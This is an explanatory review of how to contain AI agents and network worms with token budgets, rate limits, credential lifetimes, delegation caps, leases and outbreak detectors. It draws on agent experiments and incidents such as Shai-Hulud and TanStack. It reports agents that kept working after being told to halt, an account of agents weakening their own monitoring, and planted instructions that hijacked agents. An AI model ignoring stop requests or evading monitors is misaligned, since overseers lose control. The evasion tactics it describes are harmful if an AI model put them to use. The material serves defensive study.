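Agents can waste a budget as well as exceed it, especially when under attack. In *Bounded Autonomy*, Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026) built a system to counter attacks that run up an agent's bill by feeding the agent useless text or false error messages. The system limits tokens, the units of text that the customer pays for.

The system first divides a task into fixed subtasks. Each gets one budget, based on how much similar subtasks used in normal runs, and the agent can't get another by retrying, restarting or changing its name. All calls to the model and to tools pass through a gateway outside the agent. Before each call, the gateway sets aside the most the call could use, and afterwards it returns whatever is left. Total use therefore can't exceed the run's cap, provided the model's supplier counts usage correctly and enforces the maximum answer length.

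When a subtask uses up its budget, the gateway freezes it. The agent may then try to finish the subtask using a reserve of 10% of the run's tokens, which all subtasks share and which cannot be refilled. The agent gets at most three such attempts per run.

Chen and colleagues tested the system on 127 tasks, mostly customer service for airlines, shops and telephone companies. These are the results for a Qwen model with each attack at full strength:

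| Attack | Tokens without the system | Tokens with it | Change in task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 179,400 | 179,800 | None (76% both ways) |
| Useless text added repeatedly | 274,700 | 212,800 | 57% to 43% |
| One very long tool result | 912,800 | About 211,000 | 3 points lower |
| False error messages | 218,300 | 207,200 | 43% to 48% |

The worst attack multiplied token use by five without the system, but with it in place the attacks raised use by only 15 to 18% over a normal run. The limits barely affected performance when there was no attack, and a DeepSeek model even did slightly better with them, scoring 86% rather than 83%. But one attack made the agent fail noticeably more often, so an attacker who can't drive up token use much may still be able to keep the agent from finishing its work.

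The reserve raised success under the three attacks, averaged over all attack strengths, from 21–31% to 55–64%. A budget that ends the task when it runs out would have done much worse.

This design suits tasks whose steps the operator knows in advance and can check afterwards, such as changing a booking, but it would be harder to use for open-ended research. It also limits cost more tightly than harm, because a run may make up to 400 tool calls and deleting a customer's record takes very few tokens.

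### Asking agents to slow down

Asking agents to limit themselves would be easier. Munirathinam (2026) tested this in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* with a notice that a server shows to agents as they log in. One version was an instruction to go ahead but keep their rate down. Five models each had 20 trials, in which they had to check how much disk space was free.

The request had no measurable effect. The average number of commands differed by at most 0.15 from trials without a notice, and no agent mentioned pacing itself. But this is a weak test, because the job usually took a single command, which left nothing to slow down. The models, including GPT-4o, are also old, and one of the five mostly failed to register the notice. In Heng's experiment, which used a newer model, showing the team its running total reduced the median number of commands from 70 to 29, which was still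 above 20.

Munirathinam's tests of whether agents stop when asked are more informative. Two OpenAI models were partway through a longer check of a server when a notice told them to halt, and they carried on in all 40 trials. In half of these trials the notice arrived as a direct message, which the agents acknowledged every time, but they still finished the job. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 trials, so compliance depends heavily on the model. In a further test with six models, agents stopped in 28 of 120 trials when asked. Software that ended the agent's loop as soon as the notice appeared stopped the agent in all 120 trials, which was certain to happen if the software worked.

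A rate limit has to run in software that the agent can't change, such as a gateway, a mail server or a database. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened the software monitoring them. An agent that can do that could presumably also raise its own rate limit.

The operator also has to check that the limit works. Heng's first attempt at a shared budget made no difference in 27 runs because the software counted entries in an internal ledger instead of the shell commands that the agents were overusing. *Bounded Loops* describes a defect in its own enforcement software that was impossible to detect from the outside, and suggests asking which test would fail if someone deleted the enforcement. For a rate limit, the simplest such test is to have a harmless agent deliberately try to exceed it.

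## Limits on how agents use credentials

A service usually identifies whose actions to count by the credential sent with each request. The credential may be a password that a person types, a key that a program keeps in a file, or an access token, which a service issues after a login, usually with a list of permissions and an expiry date. Anyone who copies the credential gets the same access as its owner.

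Without a credential, an intruder has to find a flaw in each machine, and most attempts fail. A valid credential raises the success chance p to close to 1 on every system that accepts it, because the intruder can log in. Guan and colleagues saw this effect by accident when they left the test network's administrator passwords in their laboratory worm's files. One copy of the worm found the passwords and shared them with the others, and the worm began to spread much faster. After 80 hours the researchers interrupted every copy except one. The remaining copy sent the passwords out again, and a second wave followed because they still worked.

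### Four things to limit

An operator can limit how long a credential lasts, how often a service issues new ones, how many calls one credential may make, and how many new resources it may reach in an hour. A resource here is anything with its own permissions, such as a server, a mailbox or a code repository.

A stolen token with a short lifetime soon stops working, even if its owner never notices the theft. But expiry gives little protection if the thief can use the token to get another. Suppose a token lasts an hour and can create one new token a minute. When it expires, the thief has about 60 others, some with nearly an hour left, and each of those may be able to create more.

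Limits on single tokens also fail against someone who has taken over the account and can create tokens at will. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (2026), a study of software registries, reconstructs 12 attacks that used stolen publishing credentials between 2018 and 2026. The attacker held only a token in six of them and the maintainer's account in the other six. The cases came from public write-ups, so the even split may not hold for attacks in general.

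A limit on calls is a token bucket attached to the credential. It does little to stop data theft, because one call can copy an entire repository. A limit on new resources works more like Williamson's throttle, except that it applies to the credential instead of the computer. An agent with access to 1,000 repositories could work all day in the three it needs, but a thief trying to copy all 1,000 would have to wait.

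### How much a thief can do before the credential stops working

If c is the highest call rate the service allows, L is the credential's remaining lifetime and D is the time it takes to detect the theft and revoke the credential, then

calls by the thief ≤ c × min(L, D)

A token bucket adds its initial burst to this. The formula also assumes that the thief can't get a second credential.

Someone who steals a one-hour token that nobody revokes can make at most 36,000 calls if the rate limit is 10 a second, or 3,600 if it is one a second. A separate cap of five new resources an hour would limit the thief to five resources at either rate. The table gives the same limits for other lengths of time.

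| Time until the credential stops working | Calls at 10 per second | Calls at 1 per second | New resources at 5 per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 9,000 | 900 | 5 |
| 1 hour | 36,000 | 3,600 | 5 |
| 5 days | 4.3 million | 432,000 | 600 |
| 90 days | 78 million | 7.8 million | 10,800 |

If a service limits each token to five new resources an hour, revoking a stolen token after 15 minutes doesn't reduce the number a thief can reach, because the thief can reach all five in the first second. For faster revocation to help, the operator has to space out access, allowing one new resource every 12 minutes. If the count restarts on the hour, a token valid from 2:30 to 3:30 can reach ten new resources, five before 3:00 and five after.

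A stolen token works until it expires or its owner revokes it, whichever happens first. Cutting its lifetime from 90 days to seven therefore doesn't help if the owner always revokes stolen tokens within an hour, nor does faster detection help once the token has expired.

A cap of five new resources an hour isn't strict enough to stop an outbreak. If each new resource gives the intruder another working credential with probability p, a one-hour token leads to an average of as many as 5p further compromises. With the 63% success rate from the OpenClaw experiments, this average, R, would be about 3.2, and an outbreak can keep growing when R is above 1. A cap of one new resource an hour would lower R to 0.63.

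### Passing credentials to sub-agents

An agent that splits its work among sub-agents often has to give them access to resources. If it hands over its own credential, each sub-agent can do everything the parent can. In delegation, the agent instead passes on a narrower credential. For example, an agent that is allowed to change a whole project might give one sub-agent permission to read a single folder for ten minutes.

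Sub-agents can delegate in turn, which forms a chain. To cap its length, the service that issues the credentials records how many further steps each one allows, reduces the number by one at every handover, and refuses to issue another when it reaches zero. If each agent may have m sub-agents and the chain may have d steps, the total number of agents is at most

1 + m + m² + … + m^d

If each agent can delegate to three sub-agents, a limit of two delegation steps allows 13 agents in total, and a limit of three allows 40. An infection that spreads only by delegation stops at the last generation, even if R is well above 1.

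Each narrower credential should also expire no later than its parent, and its calls should count against the parent's allowance, for the same reason that a swarm needs a shared bucket. If the owner revokes the parent credential, the service should cancel everything issued from it, so it needs a record of the chain.

The argument for such a cap is based on arithmetic rather than experiments. An agent can also evade the cap by giving its own credential to another agent outside the official route, as the copies of the laboratory worm did with the passwords, and the service won't count the extra step. Tying each credential to a secret that can't leave one machine's hardware would prevent most of this evasion, because a copied credential wouldn't work on another machine.

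For any of these limits to work, a service has to know that it is dealing with an agent. Munirathinam points out that a server can't tell an agent from the person whose key the agent is using. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on this problem. Its draft concept paper from February 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, proposes a project to adapt existing identity and access management systems to AI agents, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*.

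Galluzzo (2026) reported in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference session in November, that the draft drew more than 600 formal responses. The project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, summarizes the comments, and NIST promises further material on a rolling basis. The project is still at the consultation stage, so companies that want limits on delegation now have to choose their own. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*, joint guidance released in May by six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. The guidance gives advice on adopting agents but does not test which limits work.

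### Shai-Hulud

The best evidence on stolen credentials comes from Shai-Hulud, a worm that spread through the npm package registry in September 2025 without using an AI agent. CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025) describes how the worm searched an infected developer's computer for credentials, including those for GitHub and the large cloud services. It sent them to the attacker and put them in a public repository. It then logged in to npm as the developer, added its code to the developer's other packages and published new versions, which could infect anyone who installed them.

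CSA Singapore's *Ongoing Supply Chain Attack Involving npm Packages* (2025) reports more than 180 infected packages, while CISA's alert of the same day reports more than 500, presumably because the agencies used counts made at different times. GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* dates the first warning to 14 September, nine days before those alerts. Growing from one package to 500 takes about nine doublings, so if the worm started around the time of the warning, the number of infected packages doubled at least once a day on average. That is slow compared with Code Red, but one infected package can reach a great many computers. The count also rises in jumps, because one developer may own dozens of packages.

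GitHub, which runs npm, stopped this wave without using rate limits. It removed the 500 or so packages and blocked new uploads that contained known traces of the worm. The block was a content filter of the kind that Moore and colleagues had favoured, and its coverage was almost ideal because every public npm release goes through one registry.

But the filter did nothing about the stolen credentials. CISA told organisations to replace all their developers' credentials immediately, so thousands of people had to do the work separately. GitHub's *Strengthening supply chain security* (2025) warns that an attacker can hoard stolen tokens and start a new campaign weeks or months later.

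A second wave came in late November, with a changed worm that could also use credentials stolen from one victim to attack through another. ITPro's *Shai Hulud malware is back with a vengeance* reports that it reached more than 19,000 GitHub repositories. GitHub doesn't say whether hoarded tokens started it, but the timing suggests they may have. On 5 November, GitHub announced in its *npm security update* (2025) that npm's old-style tokens would keep working until 19 November. It revoked them on 9 December, and the second wave came between those two dates. Announcing a deadline gives developers time to prepare, but it also lets thieves know how long they have to use stolen tokens. Charlie Eriksen, a malware researcher at Aikido, told ITPro that the attacker had "seized the moment" before the new deadline.

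### What GitHub changed

According to GitHub's *Strengthening npm security* (2025), GitHub had begun to shorten token lifetimes before the second wave. Later changes dealt with what a token can do before it expires. Several rely on two-factor authentication, which adds a second check at login, such as a physical security key that malware can't simply copy from a file.

| When | Change at npm | What it limits |
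|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | New publishing tokens last 7 days by default, down from 30, and 90 days at most, where there had been no maximum | Lifetime |
| December 2025 | Old-style tokens stop working, and a login gives a two-hour session | Lifetime |
| May 2026 | Maintainers can choose to have every release wait for an approval with two-factor authentication | Publishing |
| June 2026 | Important accounts can't change anything for 72 hours after a new email address or the use of a recovery code | Publishing and account changes |
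| July 2026 | Tokens that skip two-factor authentication can't create tokens or add maintainers | Issuance |
| January 2027 (planned) | The same tokens can't publish without a maintainer's approval | Publishing |

GitHub's *npm classic tokens revoked, session-based auth and CLI token management now available* (2025) describes the two-hour sessions, and its *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026) describes the limits on issuance.

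The lifetime limit is looser than GitHub first intended. The September plan set a seven-day lifetime for publishing tokens, but developers can still ask for 90 days, and tokens that existed in October kept their old expiry dates. A thief who steals a new 90-day token and waits three weeks still has 69 days to use it, while a seven-day token would have expired. This is a good argument for the shorter limit, but GitHub has given no figures on how many stolen tokens expired before anyone used them.

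Shorter credential lifetimes did not end the attacks. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes two more waves in May 2026, one of which infected more packages in an hour than any earlier Shai-Hulud wave. ChainDrop followed in August.

### Six minutes and five days

One of the May attacks shows where a short lifetime fails, and its consequences at another company show where one would have helped.

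On 11 May attackers tricked the automated release system of TanStack, a collection of tools for web developers, into issuing them publishing tokens. The tokens were temporary and for a single job, the kind GitHub recommends over long-lived ones. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that the attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes. At 14 a minute, a token would have to expire after about 20 seconds to limit the attackers to five releases, and the release system could then have issued another token.

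Limiting the number of packages would have done much more. Outside researchers noticed the attack about 20 minutes after the packages appeared, and a cap of five packages an hour would have left 37 of the 42 untouched by then. The same cap would also have stretched a genuine release of all 42 over about eight hours. Requiring a maintainer's approval is probably better for a project like this, since one person can approve a whole release in a few minutes.

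Detection within twenty minutes was also lucky, since TanStack said the attack could have gone unnoticed for far longer if the malware hadn't accidentally broken some of the project's tests. GitHub says a human reviewer confirms each suspected case of malware from npm's own scanning before the company acts. Skipping the reviewer would shorten D, but GitHub also says people publish more than 30,000 packages a day, so even a 1% rate of false alarms would block hundreds of legitimate releases daily.

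Waiting before installing new package versions can make up for slow detection. GitHub says that since July, Dependabot, its tool for proposing updates to the packages a project uses, has waited until a new version is three days old before proposing it, except for security fixes. With this delay, Dependabot would not have proposed the bad TanStack versions, although anybody updating by hand could still have installed them.

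Grafana Labs, a maker of monitoring software, was among the victims of the TanStack malware. The malware ran on the company's systems at 19:21 on 11 May and leaked several credentials. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) says that staff believed they had replaced all of them, but they had missed one. The rest of the timeline is unusually precise:

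| Event | Time since the leak |
|---|---|
| First malicious change made with the missed credential | 60 hours |
| Thief begins copying repositories | 66 hours |
| Security team learns of a ransom demand | 109 hours |
| Company suspends all credentials it knows to be affected | 120 hours |
| Company finishes replacing every credential the thief might have reached | 148 hours |

So D was five days, even though the company knew about the attack on the first evening and acted at once. At one call a second, a thief could have made about 430,000 calls in that time. A one-hour token would have allowed 3,600 calls and would have expired 59 hours before the first known misuse, though a thief who knew that the token was short-lived might have hurried, as the TanStack attackers did.

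The thief copied all of Grafana Labs' repositories. The company later checked 1,200 for tampering. If that was roughly the whole collection, a cap of five new repositories an hour would have limited the thief to about 300 in the 60 hours between the first misuse and the suspension. The company has since introduced a service that issues short-lived credentials with narrow permissions, and each repository had to switch to it before normal work there could resume.

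### Leases that end unless something renews them

Revocation depends on somebody finding every copy of every credential, and Grafana Labs missed one. A lease is a permission that lasts only a few seconds, so access ends unless the issuer keeps renewing it.

*A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents* (Metere, 2026) tested leases on software for supercomputer clusters, where one command from an agent can use up thousands of hours of computing time. The experiment ran 16 agents, each assigned a small physics simulation. A supervising program around each agent signed a message every second to confirm that its key was intact. Four coordinators responded by granting ten-second leases, which required agreement from at least three of them. If a lease ran out, the supervisor paused the agent and any simulation it had started.

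Metere then shut down two of the coordinators. All 16 agents paused within 7.8 to 7.9 seconds, slightly less than ten seconds because each lease ran from the agent's last message, not from the failure. None sent a new request to its language model during the pause, and all resumed about two seconds after the coordinators came back. In another run, Metere simulated tampering with one agent's key. That agent's simulation was gone in about 60 milliseconds, and the other 15 agents kept running.

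With a ten-second lease, L in the exposure formula is ten seconds, so an agent making 10 calls a second could make at most 100 more calls after the coordinators stopped renewing the lease. This assumes that the supervisor keeps working, but it ran under the same user account as the agent's job, and Metere acknowledges that the account could stop it.

Very short leases also have to be renewed reliably. The hardware key in these tests could sign only about 20 messages a second, so when about 28 programs had to renew at the same moment, eight of them paused for about a second even though nothing was wrong.

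The larger limitation is that the coordinators renewed a lease whenever the key was intact, regardless of what the agent was doing. Metere gave two agents malicious orders in their instructions and planted the same orders in notes that two others read. In the main run, three of these four agents tried to carry out the orders, and all four kept their leases until they finished. A separate program compared each job launch with a fixed list of permitted software and sizes. Over five runs, it refused all 24 planted launches and allowed all 108 legitimate ones.

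That perfect score is limited evidence, because the planted orders were for things the rules plainly forbade, such as a job on 64 processors when each agent was allowed one. The test also used a single computer and a small language model, and Metere's company sells the hardware key. But the two parts could easily work together. For example, one hijacked agent tried a forbidden job again after it was first refused, and coordinators that counted refusals could have declined to renew its lease.

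## Activity that stays below the limit

A worm's author can make it run slowly enough to avoid triggering any rate limit. An AI agent may be that slow anyway, because it waits for a language model's output before each step. How much this matters depends on how far slow activity gets before somebody notices it.

In *Very Fast Containment of Scanning Worms*, Weaver, Staniford and Paxson (2004) calculated how fast a worm could spread below the limit in a company network with 65,536 addresses, 256 of which belong to vulnerable machines. If the worm tries only addresses inside the company, one attempt in 256 succeeds. At one attempt a second, which Williamson's virus throttle allows, the number of infected machines doubles about every four minutes. If half of the attempts go outside the company, the number doubles every 8.5 minutes, and the worm still reaches every vulnerable machine in less than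 two hours.

At one attempt a minute, the doubling times become about four hours and 8.5 hours. A security team that looked at the network eight hours after the first infection would find two to four infected machines instead of 256. Weaver and colleagues considered this slow enough for people to notice the problem and act. (Their figures are really the average time an infected machine takes to find a victim. By the formula used earlier, the doubling times are about 30% shorter.)

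But an ordinary computer often contacts more than one new machine a minute, so a limit this strict can't count every new connection. Weaver and colleagues counted failed connections instead, because legitimate connections mostly succeed, while those from a worm that guesses addresses mostly fail. Their detector adds one to a machine's count for each failure, subtracts one for each success, and cancels one failure a minute. When the count goes above 10, it blocks the machine from opening new connections. The count can't fall below −20, so a machine at that minimum can still fail about 30 times before the block.

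The researchers tested this on 72 minutes of traffic between the internet and the 6,000 machines of the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Only three of the laboratory's machines went above 10, and all three were harmless. The researchers had no recordings of traffic inside the laboratory, where the detector is meant to work.

Counting failures will probably work less well for AI agents. An agent that takes its targets from a contact list rarely fails to connect, and a message that fails to deceive its reader is still delivered, so it isn't counted as a failure. *On the Adaptive Real-Time Detection of Fast-Propagating Network Worms* (Jung, Milito and Paxson, 2006) describes the same problem with ordinary worms. Its detector combined the share of failures with the rate of new contacts. On two networks, it found 12 of the 14 machines that were scanning or behaving much like a worm, with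 15 false alarms among about 4,400 machines. But it could not detect a worm that made no more than a few new contacts a second and had a target list that was at least 70% active. An infected agent working through its owner's address book would easily meet both conditions.

### When the worm's author knows the detector

Ganesh and colleagues treated the problem as a game in which the worm's author moves second. If many companies install the same detector, the author can study it and then choose the speed at which the worm spreads best. The defender therefore wants a detector that keeps growth slow whatever speed the author picks.

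Their detector keeps a running score for each machine, a method known as a cumulative sum. It uses only failed connections, because a worm could easily make some successful ones to improve its record. Each failure raises the score, and the time since the previous failure lowers it:

new score = max(0, old score + ln(λ₁/λ₀) − (λ₁ − λ₀)t)

Here t is the time since the machine's previous failure, λ₀ is the failure rate of a healthy machine, and λ₁ is the higher rate expected of an infected one. When the score reaches a limit c, the software quarantines the machine. The score never drops below zero, so an infected machine can't build up a negative score over a long period with few failures and use it to offset later ones.

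Ganesh and colleagues chose the settings using nine days of traffic from a corporate research site with about 500 machines. They assumed one failure an hour for a healthy machine and accepted about one false alarm per machine per year, which makes c about 10. The remaining setting, λ₁, depends on the highest chance of success, p, that the defender expects.

If p is 0.25, each failure adds about 5 points and each minute subtracts about 2.6. Four failures within two minutes lead to quarantine, but a machine that fails exactly once every two minutes can carry on indefinitely. The rule amounts to a token bucket for failures that holds three tokens and gains one every two minutes.

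The table applies their formulas to several values of p:

| Success chance | Failures allowed at once | Further failures allowed per hour | Shortest time for tenfold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99 | 1.1 | 4.5 days |
| 0.04 | 24 | 1.3 | 22 hours |
| 0.1 | 9 | 2 | 5.2 hours |
| 0.25 | 3 | 30 | 6.8 minutes |

When p is below about 0.04, tenfold growth takes roughly a day or more, which Ganesh and colleagues thought would give people time to develop and distribute a patch. At 0.25, it may take less than seven minutes, so only an automatic response could be fast enough. No worm that keeps a constant speed can grow faster than these limits, and a real outbreak may well be slower.

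A higher p makes the defender's job harder because the infected machine fails less often for each success, so the detector has to act after fewer failures. But a healthy machine sometimes has three failures in an afternoon, and to avoid quarantining it, the detector has to stop counting each failure soon after it happens. This is why the hourly allowance rises so steeply in the last row.

The formulas have no solution when p is above 0.5. At the 63% success rate from the OpenClaw experiments, an infected agent would infect an average of 1.7 others before its first failure, so even a detector that cut off every agent at its first failure would leave R above 1.

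Ganesh and colleagues also simulated outbreaks on the recorded traffic, with p at 0.25 and a single infected machine at the start. They ran each speed 40 times and looked at the result after half an hour:

| Worm's speed | Outbreaks stopped | Average number of infected machines where the outbreak continued |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt every 100 seconds | 40% | 34 |
| One attempt every 10 seconds | 90% | 1 |
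| One attempt a second | 85% | 2 |

At ten attempts a second, the detector stopped the worm before it infected any other machine in all 40 runs. The difference between 90% and 85% is only two runs, so it may be due to chance, but the slowest worm clearly did best. It failed about once every 133 seconds, just under the rate the detector allows, so the detector could stop it only when several failures came close together. The detector still helped somewhat, since a worm with this speed and success chance would typically reach about 90 machines in half an hour if nothing stopped it.

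### A budget that works at any speed

The slow worm evades the detector because the detector discounts old failures. In *Modeling and Automated Containment of Worms*, Sellke, Shroff and Bagchi (2005) instead gave each machine a budget of M new addresses over a long period, such as a month, with every new address counting against it. A machine that uses up its budget goes offline until someone has checked it for infection.

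In the earlier formula R = vpD, a budget keeps vD at or below M however slowly the worm works, so in the worst case

R = Mp

and the speed drops out. Sellke and colleagues modelled the outbreak as a family tree in which every infected machine makes M attempts and each attempt succeeds with probability p. A standard theorem about such trees says that the family is certain to die out if the average number of children is at most 1, so the outbreak is certain to end if M is at most 1/p. For Code Red, 1/p is about 11,930 attempts. It is best to stay well below this number, because an outbreak with R close to 1 can become large before it ends.

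Sellke and colleagues calculated how large Code Red outbreaks would get if they began with ten infected machines:

| Budget per machine | R | Total infected in 95% of outbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.84 | At most 150 |
| 7,500 | 0.63 | At most 50 |
| 5,000 | 0.42 | At most 27 |

A thousand simulated outbreaks with a budget of 10,000 agreed closely with the calculation.

Sellke and colleagues examined 30 days of outside connections made by 1,645 machines at the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory. About 97% of the machines contacted fewer than 100 different addresses, and the busiest contacted about 4,000, so a monthly budget of 5,000 addresses would not have interrupted anyone.

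The budget depends heavily on the check at the end of each period. If the software reset the counters every month without one, an infected machine would get another 5,000 attempts each month and the worm would spread indefinitely. Sellke and colleagues therefore propose resetting a machine's counter only after checking it thoroughly. If the check misses the infection, the guarantee no longer holds.

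A budget also allows a slow worm a lot of time on each machine. At one attempt a minute, it would take a week to use up 10,000 attempts, and it could steal or delete files throughout that week. The theorem limits how many machines the worm reaches, but not the damage it does on each one.

The figure for Code Red also assumes that the worm guesses addresses across the whole internet. In the company network that Weaver and colleagues described, p is 1/256 for a worm that tries only internal addresses, so the budget has to be below 256 to stop it. With a budget of 10,000, each infected machine could infect 39 others if enough vulnerable machines remained. A budget of 200 would stop the worm and would still have been enough for more than 97% of the machines in the Berkeley data, though those machines presumably contacted internal addresses as well.

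### Ten attempts for a capable agent

If an AI agent's attempts succeed one time in ten (p = 0.1), the attempt budget M has to be 10 or less. That success rate is not especially high, since it is close to the figure for the most resistant model that Wang and Saxena cite. A budget of 10 would leave no margin, while a budget of five would bring R down to 0.5. At a p of 0.63, the budget would have to be a single attempt.

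Ten new contacts a month would be far too few for most jobs, but a budget only has to last until the next reliable check. Software can replace an agent much more easily than a technician can inspect an office computer, so an agent's budget can be renewed more often. If an operator starts each coding task with a clean copy of the agent and deletes that copy afterwards, the budget could be ten new contacts per task. Many coding tasks would never reach that limit.

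This works only if the infection doesn't survive in a shared file or the agent's long-term memory, where the next copy could pick it up and start with a fresh contact budget. The operator would have to clear the file and memory too, or count the contacts of successive copies together.

The value of p is also hard to know in advance. For Code Red, anyone could estimate it by dividing the number of vulnerable machines by the number of addresses. For agents, it depends on how effective an attack is against a particular model, and it could rise overnight if someone writes a better prompt. If the operator sets a budget of ten assuming p is 0.1, but p is actually 0.3, R is 3 and the outbreak grows quickly.

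### Checking several time windows at once

A monthly budget alone would let a fast worm use its whole allowance in minutes. The defender can prevent this by applying limits over several time periods at once.

For their 2006 paper *A Multi-Resolution Approach for Worm Detection and Containment*, Sekar, Xie and colleagues studied a week of traffic from 1,133 machines in a university department. Healthy machines often contacted many new addresses in a short burst, then tended to return to familiar ones. The number of different addresses they contacted therefore rose more and more slowly as the measurement period got longer. A worm that tries new addresses at a steady rate doesn't slow down in this way, so it stands out more clearly over a long period.

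Suppose a defender wants to detect a worm that tries one new address every ten seconds. With a 20-second window, the alarm has to go off at about two addresses, a number that healthy machines routinely exceed. With a 500-second window, the threshold can be about 50. If that were the only window, a fast worm could try all 50 addresses before setting off the alarm, so Sekar and colleagues used windows from 10 to 500 seconds together, each with its own threshold.

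They compared the combination with single windows set to detect the same range of worms, using two more days of traffic. The 20-second window would have raised about 29,000 alarms a day, the 200-second window about 1,500, and the combination about 350. Some of these alarms may have been real attacks, but the researchers couldn't check because the data was anonymous. Even 350 alarms a day is a lot for a department, although fewer than 2% of the machines caused more than 65% of the alarms.

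They then simulated a worm among 100,000 machines, 5% of them vulnerable, at one attempt every two seconds. Someone quarantined each infected machine one to eight minutes after its alarm, and until then the software limited how many new addresses it could contact. These are the results after about 17 minutes:

| Defence | Vulnerable machines infected |
|---|---|
| Quarantine only | About 60% |
| Quarantine and a limit over one 20-second window | About 30% |
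| Quarantine and limits over several windows | 10% |

The researchers set both kinds of limit to interfere with healthy machines equally often, so the improvement came from the longer windows, not from stricter limits overall.

The slowest worm that Sekar and colleagues set out to detect made one attempt every ten seconds. At that rate, an outbreak of agents with a p of 0.1 would double every 70 seconds. Catching slower activity requires longer windows, such as the monthly budget.

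Figures from the other studies suggest how much a long window can add. Jung and colleagues found that more than 99.5% of the machines in their data contacted fewer than 60 others in ten minutes. A machine that made 60 new contacts every ten minutes would reach about 259,000 in a month. In the same length of time, 97% of the Berkeley machines contacted fewer than 100 outside addresses. A monthly limit could therefore be about 2,600 times stricter and still suit nearly as many machines, though the comparison is rough because the two studies counted different traffic. An operator would need similar figures for agents to choose the thresholds, but nobody seems to have published any.

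### Pooling weak evidence

Activity that looks ordinary on one machine may look suspicious if many machines show it together. Dash, Kveton and colleagues tested this in *When Gossip is Good* (2006), using five weeks of traffic from 37 machines at Intel.

An alarm set at 200 new connections in 50 seconds would have caught five well-known worms, including Slammer, with about two false alarms over the period studied. Dash and colleagues lowered the threshold to four connections. An alarm that sensitive would have produced thousands of false alarms on its own. But each machine sent its alarms to randomly chosen others, which used the reports they received to estimate whether the network was under attack. At about one false alarm a week, the machines working together could detect a worm that was ten times slower than any that individual detectors could catch at the same false alarm rate.

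An alarm of this kind shows that something is spreading, but someone still has to find the infected machines. Ganesh and colleagues avoided this by using the pooled evidence to adjust the detector on each machine. Their software estimates the share of machines that are infected, and when the estimate rises, it lowers c, the score at which it quarantines a machine. For example, if the estimate goes from 0.2% to 2%, c falls from about 10.1 to 7.8, and three failures in quick succession are then enough for quarantine instead of four.

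In their simulations at a p of 0.25, slow worms still infected more machines than fast ones when pooling was used, but after half an hour the software had quarantined every infected machine in all the runs. Without pooling, it had stopped only 40% of the slowest worm's outbreaks.

Weaver and colleagues used a simpler rule. They divided a network into 512 small groups of addresses, each behind its own detector. When one detector blocks a machine, all the others become slightly stricter:

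threshold = T × (1 − θ)^X

where T is the normal threshold, X is the number of blocks in force across the network, and θ sets how strongly the detectors react. In the simulations T was 10, and half of the worm's attempts went outside the network. An infected machine therefore made about five useful attempts before its detector blocked it, and the outbreak could grow only if more than 20% of addresses were vulnerable.

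Cooperation hardly changed that 20%, because a worm that is already dying out causes too few blocks to affect the other detectors. Above 20%, cooperation greatly reduced the share of machines infected. For instance, if 25% of addresses are vulnerable, R starts at 1.25. The highest θ in the simulations was 0.0003. At that value, about 740 blocks, or about 2% of the vulnerable machines, bring the threshold down from 10 to 8 and R down to 1.

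The simulations assumed that news of each block arrives instantly. If a detector had to notify the other groups one by one, a worm that tried addresses as fast as the notifications went out could try about 256 on average before any threshold changed. Messages have plenty of time to arrive when a worm is slow, so pooling is particularly well suited to slow activity.

### When false alarms spread

The same feedback can start from a false alarm, which makes every detector stricter and may cause more false alarms, which make the detectors stricter still. Weaver and colleagues call this cooperative collapse, and it could block much of a network with no worm present. An attacker who already controls machines in several groups could also trigger it deliberately.

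False alarms also have a reproduction number, which is the average number of further false alarms that each one causes. If lowering the threshold by one blocks g more healthy machines, this number is about θTg, and the cascade grows if it is above 1. In the Berkeley traffic, lowering the threshold from 10 to 5 would have blocked three more machines, so g was about 0.6. With a θ of 0.0003, each false alarm would cause about 0.002 others, far too few for the cascade to grow. With a θ of 0.2, each would cause 1.2 others, and the cascade would grow.

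The calculation assumes that healthy machines fail independently, but they don't always. If a popular service goes down, thousands of agents may fail to reach it and try again at the same moment. The detectors would register failures everywhere, as in an outbreak, and might block the agents that could restore the service. Weaver and colleagues suggest a minimum threshold and a gradual return to normal after each alarm. The minimum keeps some work going during a false alarm, but it also lets a real worm keep spreading slowly. Operators could also exclude failures that clearly come from one broken service.

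### Many identities

An attacker with many identities can keep each one within its own rate limit. A swarm of agents can do the same when each agent has its own limit. Weaver and colleagues consider a machine that obtains k network addresses. The machine can make k times as many attempts before the detectors block all its addresses, so the share of vulnerable machines that the network can tolerate falls by a factor of k.

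The budget theorem changes in the same way. If one infected agent can act through k identities, the budget for each identity must be below 1/(kp). With p = 0.1 and ten identities, that bound is one attempt per identity. With 20,000 accounts, the size of the largest network Anthropic found, no useful budget per account could be low enough.

*Detecting Stealthy, Distributed SSH Brute-Forcing* (Javed and Paxson, 2013) shows that attackers do spread their activity this thinly. SSH is a common way to log in to a computer remotely, and brute-forcing means trying many passwords. In one attack on two decoy servers in Norway, 4,158 machines made 44,513 attempts over 78 days. Together they made about 570 attempts a day, but each machine averaged only about one a week, fewer than a user who has forgotten a password might make.

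To find such attacks, Javed and Paxson analysed eight years of logins at the Berkeley laboratory. They first excluded about 7,500 machines that were easy to catch individually, because each had at least 20 failed logins in an hour on one server. For the rest, they counted failures across the whole site. They measured failures per fixed number of login attempts instead of per hour, since a busy hour brings more mistakes even when nobody is attacking. They then used a cumulative-sum detector to find periods when the failure count stayed unusually high.

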